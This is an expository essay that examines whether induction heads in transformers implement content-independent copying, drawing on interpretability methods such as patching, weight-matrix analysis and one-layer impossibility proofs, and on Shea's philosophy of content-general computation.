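# Whether transformer circuits such as induction heads implement content-independent algorithms

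## What is in dispute, and what is a transformer circuit?

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, takes in text and predicts what comes next. An induction head is a small component that forms in many transformers during training. When the text contains some item A followed by B, and A later appears again, the head makes B a more likely prediction. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the head makes "sat" more likely. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) first described these heads, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examined them at length. Both papers came from researchers at the AI company Anthropic.

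A network could predict B after "A B ... A" in two ways. It could use what it stored during training about which words tend to follow which. "Obama" often follows "Barack", so a network with that pair in its weights will predict "Obama" without any help from the earlier text. Or it could find the previous A and copy what followed it. The two methods mostly agree on ordinary text, so it is a poor test of which one the network is using. They give different predictions in a story about a man named Barack Levy, where the stored pair still favours "Obama" and copying gives "Levy". They differ more sharply on random strings, which have no regularities to store, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated random sequence.

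The dispute is over whether this copying follows one general rule or relies on many separate learned associations. Olsson and colleagues call it a simple algorithm whose rule applies regardless of what A and B are. The philosophers Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, go further. They liken the place where the network stores A to a variable in a classical program, and they class the copying as what the philosopher Nicholas Shea calls non-content-specific computation (roughly, one procedure for every content). On the opposing view, the copying depends on associations learned case by case. Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, describes a basic deep network as a large collection of trained input-output dispositions, in which the right response to pictures of cherries can't be inferred from the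 right response to pictures of trains. An induction head might also be a large collection of associations, one that looks uniform on the cases tried so far. Shea treats the question as empirical and allows that some transformer components may be relatively non-content-specific.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the dispute to a dilemma that Fodor and Pylyshyn posed to neural-network modellers in 1988. Anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" also understands "Paul loves Jerry". According to the dilemma, neural networks either fail to explain such regularities or explain them merely by implementing a classical symbolic machine. Today's sceptics grant that language models do well on inputs close to their training data, but deny that they do so reliably on other inputs. A general procedure and a learned association should differ on those other inputs,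 because an association learned from particular cases may not hold for cases unlike them.

Test scores alone cannot settle the dispute, because a model can give the right answers for the wrong reasons. Saying that a language model "only" predicts the next word does not help either. That treats the training objective as a full account of what the model does, a mistake Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. The remaining option is to examine the model's internal mechanism.

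### The parts of a transformer

A transformer reads and predicts tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). The model first maps each token to a vector, a long list of numbers called the token's embedding.

From there on the model keeps one running vector at every token position, and each layer reads that vector and adds something to it. Elhage and colleagues call it the residual stream. It does no processing of its own. At any depth it is simply the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added:

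$$x^{(L)} = x^{(0)} + u^{(1)} + u^{(2)} + \dots + u^{(L)}$$

where $x^{(0)}$ is the embedding and $u^{(l)}$ is the contribution of layer $l$. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Layers can therefore keep different kinds of information in different subspaces, that is, in different sets of directions within the stream. What one layer writes into a subspace stays there unless a later layer actively deletes it. A subspace that could hold the identity of any token whatever would be the nearest thing in a transformer to a named memory slot, which is why the idea matters so much to those who see variables in these networks. The slots need not be clean, though. Halfway through a 50-layer model, on Elhage and colleagues' estimate, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the dimensions of the stream by about a hundred to one, so a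 good deal of information has to share the space.

Information moves between positions through attention heads. Each layer has several, and they work in parallel. At position $i$, a head assigns a weight $A_{ij}$ to each position $j$ up to and including $i$ (never a later one), and adds to the stream at $i$ a weighted sum of what it read:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The head computes the weights by comparing positions. It multiplies $x_i$ by one matrix, $W_Q$, to get a "query", multiplies each $x_j$ by another, $W_K$, to get a "key", and gives more weight to the keys that match the query best. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ play no part in this comparison, so Elhage and colleagues split a head into a QK circuit, which determines which positions it attends to, and an OV circuit, which determines what it copies from them. A head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions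 of the stream, so two heads can write to non-overlapping subspaces without interfering with each other.

After the attention heads, each layer has a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a small conventional network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Elhage and colleagues had made little progress in understanding MLPs and studied only attention-only models with at most two layers. GPT-3, a large model of the time, has 96 layers, each with both attention and an MLP. The clearest descriptions of induction heads come from these toy attention-only models, and applying those descriptions to large models requires further evidence.

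At the end, an "unembedding" matrix converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A normalising step then turns the logits into probabilities. Anything that adds to B's logit makes B more likely if the other logits stay the same.

A transformer with no layers can store word pairs in its embedding and unembedding matrices. It embeds a token and immediately unembeds it, so its logits depend only on the current token and the product $W_U W_E$. At best, it can approximate how often each token follows each other token. Elhage and colleagues point out that every larger transformer contains the same direct path, which helps with pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama". The two ways of reaching B can therefore coexist in one network and contribute to the same logits, and a correct "Obama" may result from both.

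Copying from earlier text is a simple case of in-context learning, in which a model improves at a task by using material in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Some researchers measure in-context learning by how much a few worked examples improve the model's performance, while Olsson and colleagues measure it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

### Circuits

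A network can be drawn as a graph, with components such as heads and neurons as the nodes and the flow of information as the edges. A circuit is a part of that graph that produces a particular behaviour. (The terms "QK circuit" and "OV circuit" use the word more narrowly, for parts of a single head.) Researchers who report a circuit usually claim that its components are enough for the behaviour, but seldom that they have found the smallest such set, as Heimersheim and Nanda acknowledge in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024).

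They also describe an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies the identity of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The head is a previous-token head, which records at each position which token came just before. A true previous-token head does this for any pair of words, whereas the neuron responds only to this combination. A single circuit can thus contain both a general part and a highly specific one, and the word "circuit" doesn't specify which kind of part is responsible for the behavior.

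### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest way to find out what a component does is to remove it. In an ablation, the experimenter replaces a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many texts, and checks which behaviour gets worse. Olsson and colleagues ablated induction heads in small models and found that in-context learning fell greatly. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) ablated heads that copy token by token, and their models began to paraphrase passages that they would otherwise have copied word for word. Some route from the earlier text to the output therefore still worked, and it preserved meaning better than exact wording.

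Ablation is still an imprecise test. The activations (internal values) behind "The Colosseum is in" carry several facts, including that the sentence is English, that it concerns a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Knocking out a component that matters to any of these will hurt the answer. Knocking out an important head can also have little effect, because networks sometimes contain backup heads that take over when the usual ones fail. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work by McGrath and colleagues in which this compensation made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect.

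Activation patching is more selective than deleting an activation, because it replaces the activation with the corresponding one from a different input. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting the activation at one chosen component with the saved one. If the logit of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls, the component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Because the two prompts differ only in the landmark, the patch tests only for information about that difference. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead test where the model keeps track of the language.

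The direction of the swap also matters. In the Nobel circuit, patching activations from random words into a run on "Nobel Peace" breaks the completion "Prize" whether the patch changes the word embeddings, the head or the neuron, so each is necessary. The reverse test patches activations from "Nobel Peace" into a run on random words, one component at a time. Only the neuron restores "Prize" on its own; the head's output has no effect without the embedding of "Peace". An experimenter who ran only this second test would miss most of the circuit. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also found, in experiments on models of up to six billion parameters, that changing the method or metric could lead to different interpretations.

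A patching experiment uses a particular set of prompts, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that it supports no conclusion about behaviour outside that set. This limits what patching can show about induction heads, because the claim that a head applies one rule whatever A and B are covers every token in the vocabulary. Even careful patching on common English nouns tests that claim on only a small part of the vocabulary.

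### Reading information against using it

Much research on neural networks only reads their internal states, usually with a probe, which is a separate classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the network's activations. If a probe can tell whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With the right apparatus, one might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use it. Probes can also rely on spurious correlations. Attention weights require similar care because they show where a head attends, but not what later layers do with the information it copies.

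Showing that a model uses information requires an intervention. To test whether it uses grammatical number, an experimenter erases the information about singular and plural from the activations and checks whether the verb still agrees with its subject. Lasri and colleagues did this in 2022, and the model made more agreement errors. Millière and Buckner count this as strong evidence that the model had relied on the information.

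Reading an intermediate vector can also understate its effect on the model's answer. The "logit lens" reads such a vector by applying the unembedding matrix to it, as if it came from the final layer. Lincroft and colleagues applied this to the layer 20 vector at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. The top reading was "France", and "Paris" came third. But when they patched the same vector into a prompt about the Colosseum, the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

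For induction heads, then, an experimenter would have to change the record "the token before this one was A" at the position of B so that it names another token, C, and see whether the model now continues C with B. Decoding the record from that position is not enough.

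## How does an induction head work?

An induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Elhage and colleagues show the two at work on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, where the model splits the name "Dursley" into several tokens, beginning with "D" and "urs". When "D" appears again later in the paragraph, the induction head attends from there to the earlier "urs" and raises the logit of "urs". It attends to that position because "D" came just before it, information that the position holds only after the previous-token head has copied it there.

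### The two heads

The previous-token head at B's position attends one step back to A and adds a transformed copy of A's vector to the residual stream, ideally in a subspace that nothing else uses. B's position then holds information about both its own token, B, and the preceding token, A. At the second A, the induction head forms its query from the current token and compares it with the information about the preceding token at each position so far. The query matches at B's position, so the head attends there and copies B, which raises B's logit as the next token.

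The two heads select positions in different ways. In *How Transformers Get Rich*, Wang, E and colleagues (2024) prove that two layers with one head each, and no MLPs, are enough for an induction head. In their construction, the first layer's query and key matrices are zero, so attention depends only on the distance between positions, not on the tokens themselves. The second layer ignores distance and compares tokens. Trained heads are less precise. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analysed, the first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, but also to the current token and the one two places back.

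If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text. The vector it copies from there is small, so the head adds almost nothing.

This account predicts that the first layer affects the output only through the information it passes to the second. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tested this on a trained two-layer model that solved its in-context learning task 99.99 per cent of the time. The test removed the first-layer heads' direct contribution to the output while keeping the second layer's attention patterns and value vectors as they were in the intact run. Accuracy fell to 99.98 per cent. At earlier checkpoints in training, the first-layer heads did contribute directly, so the two layers' roles are cleanly separated only in the finished model.

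### The matrices

To see what would make this procedure general, one has to look at the weights. The score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$, and the attention weight that follows from it, are

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}$$

Most implementations divide the attention score by a constant, which the weights can absorb. The query and key matrices affect the score only through their product, so Elhage and colleagues treat $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ as a single matrix. They do the same with $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$.

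Let $t_j$ be the one-hot vector for the token at position $j$: a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. Its embedding is $W_E t_j$. If the previous-token head attends entirely to the previous position, then after the first layer the stream at position $j$ is

$$x_j = W_E\, t_j + W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} W_E\, t_{j-1}$$

The first part stands for the current token and the second for the record of the token before it. Both the query and the key now have two parts, so the induction head's score is a sum of four terms. The term that does the matching pairs the current token on the query side with the recorded token on the key side:

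$$t_i^\top M\, t_{j-1}, \qquad M = W_E^\top\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E$$

Here $W_{QK}^{\text{ind}} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ is the product of the two heads' weights. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the second head computes its keys from the first head's output. In Q-composition, the earlier head's output affects the later head's queries, and in V-composition it affects what the later head copies. V-composition only combines two movements of information into one longer movement, while K- and Q-composition change where the later head attends in ways no single head can reproduce. When Elhage and colleagues ablated the V-composition terms in their two-layer model, the loss hardly changed.

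On the output side, the induction head adds $\sum_j A_{ij}\, C\, t_j$ to the logits, where

$$C = W_U\, W_{OV}^{\text{ind}}\, W_E$$

$M$ and $C$ are tables with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. An entry of $M$ measures how strongly a current token matches a recorded one. An entry of $C$ measures how much attending to one token raises the logit of another.

The matching term does not depend on which token B is, and the head copies B regardless of what A is. Olsson and colleagues describe information about the attended token as largely irrelevant to where an induction head attends. In a real network, this separation between matching and copying also depends on the other three terms of the score being small. One of them compares the current token directly with B, and if it were large, the head would attend more to some continuations than others even without a match.

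Elhage and colleagues measured K-composition by the size of the product $W_{QK}^{\text{ind}} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ relative to the sizes of its two factors, minus the value expected for random matrices of the same shape. Their first plot showed a single first-layer head feeding the induction heads, though they later found a bug in the library used to make it. In the corrected plot, the previous-token head is still central, but two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Even this small model therefore learned something more complex than the minimal textbook circuit.

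Some models use a different mechanism. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of "pointer arithmetic" in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. An earlier head attends from the second A to the first A and copies its position. The induction head then uses Q-composition to shift that position forward by one and attends to the token there. This requires a model that adds positional information to the residual stream, and the models in their main experiments do not.

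### A worked example

Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, build an induction head by hand out of one-hot vectors, and the same approach makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Take a vocabulary of four tokens, A, B, C and D, and the sequence C A B D A. Give each position eight numbers, four for the current token and four for the preceding one. After the first layer, the vector at B's position is

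$$(0,1,0,0 \;\mid\; 1,0,0,0)$$

which stands for "B here, A before". The induction head's query reads the first four numbers at the final A. Its keys read the last four numbers at each position and multiply them by 5. The match score is therefore 5 where the recorded token is A, and 0 at the other four positions.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | C | A | B | D | A |
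| Recorded preceding token | none | C | A | B | D |
| Match score for the query A | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.974 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The attention weight on B is

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 4} = \frac{148.4}{152.4} \approx 0.97$$

If the copying matrix raises each attended token's own logit by the same amount $\beta$ per unit of attention, B's logit rises by about $0.97\beta$. The logits of C and D rise by $0.007\beta$ each, and A's rises by $0.013\beta$ because two of the other positions hold an A.

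If we swap A and D throughout, the sequence becomes C D B A D. The query and the recorded token at B's position are now both D, so the score there is again 5. The attention weight is still 0.97 and the prediction is still B.

Suppose instead that training had left D with a match score of only 2. On the swapped sequence the weight on B would be

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + 4} = \frac{7.4}{11.4} \approx 0.65$$

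The head follows the same steps in the same order, but less reliably. B would still be the top answer, so a test that recorded only the top answer would show no difference between A and D.

The difference grows with the length of the text, because every further position adds to the denominator. With 500 positions and a single match, a score of 5 puts a weight of about 0.23 on B, and a score of 2 puts about 0.015. Restoring the weight to 0.97 would require a match score of about 9.8. A lower match score that looks harmless on five tokens can therefore make the head fail on a page of prose, and a head that treats all tokens alike on short prompts may not do so on long ones.

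### Where generality would sit in the weights

In the first version of the example, the matching matrix $M$ is five times the identity matrix and the copying matrix $C$ is $\beta$ times the identity, so the head treats every token the same way. Lowering D's match score to 2 changes only D's entry on the diagonal of $M$.

Off-diagonal entries also affect the attention weights. If A also matched a recorded C with a score of 4, then position 2, which follows the C, would receive more attention, and the weight on B would fall from 0.97 to about 0.72. Such entries could be useful in a language model. Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads in large models match similar tokens as well as identical ones, which requires the matrix to have sizeable entries for pairs of related tokens.

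In a real head, neither $M$ nor $C$ can be an exact multiple of the identity. The identity matrix for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has rank 50,000, but $M$ and $C$ both pass through the head's 64 or 128 dimensions, so their rank can't be higher than that. The tokens therefore have to share directions, which makes some of the off-diagonal entries nonzero.

How much that matters depends on how much better each token matches itself than any other token. In *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup*, Hampe, Strobl and colleagues (2025) compress each token to an angle on a circle, which takes only two numbers however large the vocabulary is. Every token still matches itself best, so a head that puts all its attention on the highest score always retrieves the right value. But with 1,000 tokens, the correct score is only 0.00001 higher than the nearest wrong one, and ordinary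 attention would spread almost evenly over the two. Adding a second, well-chosen frequency, for a total of four numbers per token, raises the margin to about 0.0077. When Hampe and colleagues scaled the scores up far enough, all the versions they tried achieved perfect accuracy on randomly generated dictionaries.

The simplest way for an induction head to treat all tokens uniformly is for its matrix of token-matching scores to be close to a multiple of the identity. Lookup can be correct for every token without this, but each token's score for matching itself must be the highest in its row, by a margin large enough for the length of the text.

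The proof by Wang and colleagues shows how little the architecture settles here. They define the idealised induction head by the formula

$$\sum_{s=2}^{L-1} x_s \;\mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left( x_L^\top W^* x_{s-1} \right)$$

where $x_L$ is the current token's vector, $x_{s-1}$ an earlier token's and $x_s$ that of the token after it. $W^*$ is the matching matrix, and the proof works for any choice of it. With the identity, the head matches every token with itself. With another matrix, it might match only the few hundred commonest words and handle the rest badly. Two layers can represent both heads equally well, so the existence proof supports the possibility of a general procedure and says nothing about which matrix training produces.

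### The eigenvalue test

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $M$ and $C$ have 2.5 billion entries each. That is too many to read, so Elhage and colleagues summarised the matrices with a number based on eigenvalues.

An eigenvector of $C$ is a combination of tokens $v$ that the matrix multiplies by a single number $\lambda$, the eigenvalue, so that $Cv = \lambda v$. If $\lambda$ is positive, attending to that combination of tokens raises the logits of the same combination, which is a form of copying. A multiple of the identity, $\beta I$, has $\beta$ as its only eigenvalue. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones, so a head whose eigenvalues are nearly all positive is unlikely to have arisen by chance. In a one-layer model with 12 heads, 10 qualified as copying heads under this test, and inspecting the weights gave the same result.

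The same test applies to $M$, where positive eigenvalues suggest that tokens match themselves. In the two-layer model, all the induction heads were at the extreme positive end for both matrices. This result could be circular, because Elhage and colleagues had selected these heads for their strong K-composition and then examined the K-composition term. They reply that a large product of two matrices need not be positive, and nothing in the selection required the copying matrices to be positive either. That seems right, so the result is good evidence that these heads match and copy.

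They are also frank about the test's faults. One is that copying has no agreed definition. In slightly larger models they saw heads that pick up gender, number and tense from nearby words, which is copying in some sense but not the copying of tokens. The other fault is mathematical. A matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logit of a token it is supposed to copy. A small case shows how:

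$$C = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -3 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 1 and 2. But according to the first column, attending to the first token lowers that token's logit by 1 and raises the other's by 2, which is the opposite of copying.

Such cases are possible because the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, so a high entry for one token can offset a low entry for another. Elhage and colleagues therefore took positive eigenvalues to mean that a matrix copies on average. They also considered looking at the diagonal directly, or counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. These alternatives also pointed to copying, but Elhage and colleagues did not consider any of the measures fully robust.

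An average can't show that the rule applies regardless of what A and B are. The uneven matching matrix in the worked example, with 5, 5, 5 and 2 on its diagonal, has only positive eigenvalues, and still would if the 2 were 0.01. The eigenvalue test can therefore separate heads that copy from heads that do something else, but it can't show that a head copies every token, let alone equally well. Elhage and colleagues also ran their heads on repeated random tokens, which is a more direct check of behaviour.

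In ordinary language models, $M$ and $C$ describe only part of the path from token to logit, because an MLP between the two heads can change the residual stream in ways that no product of matrices can represent.

### Why one attention layer is not enough

With a single attention layer, every key is computed directly from an embedding. The key at B's position can carry information about B and about the position, but none about A. A head at the second A could attend to the first A, since the two tokens match, but it would then copy A. To attend to B, it would need an association between A and B stored in its weights.

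Elhage and colleagues found that one-layer models rely on stored associations called skip-trigrams. A skip-trigram links an earlier token, the current token and a likely next one, as in "keep ... in mind". Most heads in these models copy tokens, but only to places where the statistics of the training data already make the copied token plausible. The associations are also crude. One head may attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at", which promotes "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay". Because its output depends only on "keep", it also promotes "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind". Elhage and colleagues compare this to a look-up table, and the two-layer mechanism to a program running an algorithm.

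A larger table might of course do better. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove how large a one-layer model would have to be. Their task is the induction head's own, except that only the most recent earlier occurrence counts. Let $h$ be the number of heads, $m$ the embedding dimension and $p$ the number of bits of precision. For texts of $n$ tokens, one layer needs

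$$h\,m\,p = \Omega(n)$$

which means that the product must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. Two layers can manage with a fixed number of heads, a fixed dimension and a precision that grows only with $\log n$.

The proof uses the transformer to send a message. Alice has a list of $k$ bits. Bob has a number between 1 and $k$, and wants the bit at that place in the list. Alice may send him one message, and since she doesn't know which bit he wants, the message has to be at least $k$ bits long. Together they write out Alice's bits as a sequence for the transformer, with a question mark before the bit Bob wants, a 0 before each of the others, and another question mark at the end. A model that solves the induction task will output the bit that followed the first question mark, which is the one Bob wants.

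In one attention layer, the output at the last position is a weighted average, and each position's contribution depends only on its own token and place. Alice can therefore add up the contributions of her bits without knowing where Bob's question mark is. She sends him the totals, which take about $mp$ bits for each head, or $hmp$ bits for all $h$ heads, and Bob adds his own part to finish the calculation. So $hmp$ can't be much smaller than $k$, because Alice would then have sent fewer bits than the minimum. With two layers, she can't compute the totals alone, because the first layer mixes Bob's markers into the positions of her bits before the second layer compares anything.

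The theorem describes how $hmp$ must grow with the length of the text, and it does not exclude every layer of ordinary size. For example, a layer with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers has an $hmp$ of about 147,000, so the bound does not rule it out for a text of 1,000 tokens. Training experiments give more direct evidence than the theorem of whether such a model could learn the task.

Hampe and colleagues tested two layouts for a closely related task, looking up a key in a list of key-value pairs. When each key shared a position with its value, small one-layer models learned to retrieve values from lists of 100 pairs, over a vocabulary of 1,000, with more than 99 per cent accuracy once their vectors had 16 dimensions. When the value came one position after its key, as B comes after A, models of the same sizes stayed below 1 per cent. Even on lists of 10 pairs with a vocabulary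 of 20, their best accuracy was about 22 per cent. The comparison isolates the role of the previous-token head, which brings each key to the position of its value so that a single layer can then do the lookup. *InfoFlow* (2026) proves a similar gap between one layer and two for another task, and its explanation is much the same. One layer can compare each token with the sequence only once, while two layers can first find each token's most relevant neighbour and then combine the results.

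*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers with one head each can also match on the last $k$ tokens, for any $k$, instead of only the last one. Earlier constructions needed either a third layer or more heads. But the proof uses more than six dimensions for every token in the vocabulary, or more than 300,000 for a vocabulary of 50,000. Language models have far fewer dimensions, so their heads have to use the overlapping representations described above.

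If the obstacle is that B's key lacks information about A, supplying that information another way should remove it. Olsson and colleagues tried this with a "smeared key" design, which mixes each position's key with the one before it. One-layer models with smeared keys showed the sudden improvement in in-context learning that normally accompanies induction heads, while ordinary one-layer models did not. *Phase Space Attention* (2026) reports a similar effect from a different change to the keys. In unmodified models, a probe on the residual stream after one attention layer predicted the next token 0.86 per cent of the time, compared with 0.78 per cent for guessing. With a strong enough modification, the probe recovered the token at every depth tested, and ablation confirmed that the models used the new route.

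## What does content-independence mean?

An induction head with a perfectly even matching matrix would treat every token the same way. Whether that would make its computation content-independent depends on the definition. The most careful definition comes from the philosophy of mind, where Shea distinguishes two ways a system can move from one representation to another. A representation is an internal state that stands for something, and the thing it stands for is its content. For example, a pattern of activation in an image classifier may stand for a cherry.

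### Shea's distinction

A step between representations is faithful to content if it tends to lead from correct representations to correct ones. Logical deduction is the strictest case, because true premises guarantee a true conclusion. A trained image classifier offers no such guarantee, but its label is likely to be right, and Shea (2024), in *Concepts at the Interface*, counts that as enough. He leaves open exactly how reliable such steps have to be.

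Suppose someone learns that Fido is a dog and concludes directly that Fido barks. The step is usually right, but only because most dogs bark. If "dog" were replaced with "parrot", it would usually be wrong. Shea calls a step like this content-specific because it is faithful only due to the particular contents of its input and output.

In the inference "All sparrows fly, Abe is a sparrow, therefore Abe flies", the conclusion still follows if we replace sparrows with robins or flying with singing. This step is content-independent, which Shea calls "non-content-specific" in his paper and "content-general" in his book.

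He also gives a rougher way to tell the two apart. Knowing that a system should expect dogs to bark doesn't help you work out what it should expect of parrots. But anyone who knows what to conclude from "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man" can work out what to conclude from "All meerkats are skittish, Oleg is a meerkat".

Logical words cannot be substituted this freely. The sparrow inference fails if "some" replaces "all". In the book, Shea therefore counts a step as content-general if its faithfulness depends at most on the content of "broadly-logical" terms, such as "all", "and" and "if ... then".

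The same conclusion can come from either kind of step. A person who moves from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" may have combined a stored premise, "dogs bark", with a general rule of inference, or may just have a disposition to make that particular move. Shea cites a reading experiment by Lea, Mulligan and Walton that bears on the difference. Readers learned that Nathan could not give his wedding speech unless he arrived before the food, and later that he got back halfway through the meal. They then read that the groom's mother complimented him on his speech. Readers who had inferred that he missed it should slow down at that sentence, but they did so only if they had read the "unless" premise shortly before or a cue had reminded them of it. In another story, an angry husband threw a porcelain vase at a wall, and readers slowed down at a later mention of the intact vase without needing any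 premise about vases. The inference about the speech seems to have depended on an explicit premise, while the inference about the vase seems to have depended on a built-in expectation.

### Variables, structure and levels

Content-independence does not require variables, which are placeholders whose values are still open. The step from $(x-1)^2 = x^2 - 2x + 1$ to $2x = x^2 + 1 - (x-1)^2$ uses a variable and holds whatever $x$ is. But the sparrow inference has none, because sparrows, Abe and flying are particular contents throughout. Shea's main example from AI is a network that compares its current situation with each situation recorded in a separate memory store. It calculates similarity in the same way every time, but on specific memories.

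Variables are therefore unnecessary for content-independence. Shea's paper describes them as a particularly flexible way of computing content-independently, but the book makes clear that they are not sufficient for it. Shea suggests that a mental mechanism for detecting cheats might store its rule using variables that range only over people and social exchanges. The rule would use variables but still be correct only for that subject matter.

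Content-independence is also different from compositional structure, which means that representations consist of parts that can recombine. "Fido is a dog" has such parts, yet the step to "Fido barks" is content-specific. And a stored memory can be a single vector with no separable parts and still enter the general similarity calculation. Shea presents this as a shift of emphasis from earlier debates about neural networks, which were mostly about how representations are built and less about what the system does with them.

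Whether a computation is content-independent also depends on the level of description. Every neural network multiplies activations by weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function, whatever the input. If that were enough, every network would be content-independent and the term would be useless. Shea's claims apply at the level where patterns of activation across a layer stand for things that matter to the task, such as trains and cherries. At that level, the question is whether the network transforms both patterns in the same way or has learned a separate response to each.

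The levels are easy to confuse in convolutional networks, a common design for images. These networks apply the same weights to every region of a picture, so they treat a given pattern of edges the same way in the top left corner as in the bottom right. But the weights may treat another pattern of edges quite differently, and Shea concludes that the steps can still be content-specific. Similarly, an attention head uses the same matrices at every position in a text, which makes it uniform across positions but not necessarily across tokens.

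### What Shea expects of trained networks

Shea expects the steps between a basic network's layers to be mostly content-specific because he pictures such a network as a collection of separate dispositions. As evidence, he cites Güçlü and van Gerven's analysis of an image classifier whose early layers progress from contrast and edges, through contours and textures, to parts of objects. Different arrangements of edges seem to lead to different shapes, much like a collection of dog-barks steps. His book adds a more detailed case from Olah and colleagues, in which units that detect left-facing and right-facing fur feed units for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. These feed units that detect a dog's head facing either way.

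Shea doesn't think neural networks are limited to such steps. One network with a memory store learned to report which item played a given role in a story, even when the right answer went against the correlations in its training data. He also points to transformer components that attend to the object of a sentence, or that track which expressions refer to the same thing. He calls these operations "relatively" non-content-specific, and the qualification seems right, since a component that finds grammatical objects still depends on what kind of word it is processing.

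But elsewhere in the same paper, he counts GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in its prompt as a success for the other style of computation, which in effect dedicates machinery to a very large number of possible input sequences. He wrote this in 2021, a year before Olsson and colleagues linked this kind of learning to induction heads, so he could not take their work into account. In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, a reply to commentators on the book, Shea still describes research on the internal mechanisms of trained networks as in its infancy.

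### Older standards: systematicity, roles and algebraic rules

Fodor and Pylyshyn required systematicity, the link between understanding "Jerry loves Paul" and understanding "Paul loves Jerry". Systematicity concerns the pattern among a system's abilities, while content-independence concerns how the system carries out a single step. A network could understand both sentences because its trainers taught it each one separately, but that would not have satisfied Fodor and Pylyshyn, who wanted systematicity to follow from how the system is built. Conversely, a device that copies any word it receives may be content-independent without representing who loves whom.

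Role-filler independence is closer to Shea's idea. A system has it if it can reason about a relation whichever items stand in it. Shea's example is a family tree drawn with portraits. Every portrait shows a particular person, so the tree contains no variables, but the line for "parent of" can join any two portraits.

In the book, role-filler independence requires an element to mean the same thing wherever it occurs. If "green" means one thing in "green leaf" and another in "green tomato", that way of combining words lacks it. Shea argues that content-independent inference needs a good degree of role-filler independence, at least within a single step. If "human" changed its meaning between "all humans are mortal" and "Socrates is human", the conclusion that Socrates is mortal might not follow. This constraint matters for transformers because two occurrences of a word can start with the same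 embedding but have considerably different representations by the middle of the network.

The psychologist Gary Marcus proposed a standard that is easier to test. He studied what he called algebraic rules, open-ended relationships that apply to any item, just as $x$ in $y = x + 2$ can be any number. In 1999 he and his colleagues looked for such rules in seven-month-old infants. Sixteen infants listened for about two minutes to made-up three-word sentences. Some heard only sentences of the form ABA, such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li", and others heard only ABB, such as "ga ti ti" and "li na na". The experimenters then played test sentences made entirely of new words, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", from a loudspeaker behind a flashing light, and measured how long each infant kept looking at the light.

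Fifteen of the 16 infants looked longer when the sentence broke the familiar pattern, averaging 9.0 seconds compared with 6.3. They could not have been relying on which words usually follow which, because they had never heard the test words. A second experiment used different words to rule out learned sequences of speech sounds, such as voiced and unvoiced consonants. A third compared AAB with ABB, since an infant could tell ABA from ABB just by noticing whether a word came twice in a row. Both gave the same result. A simple recurrent network, an early neural network for sequences, could not distinguish the two kinds of test sentence, because it adjusted its connections for each word separately and so learned nothing about words absent from its training. Marcus and his colleagues concluded that infants can represent relations between variables, for example that the first item is the same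 as the third.

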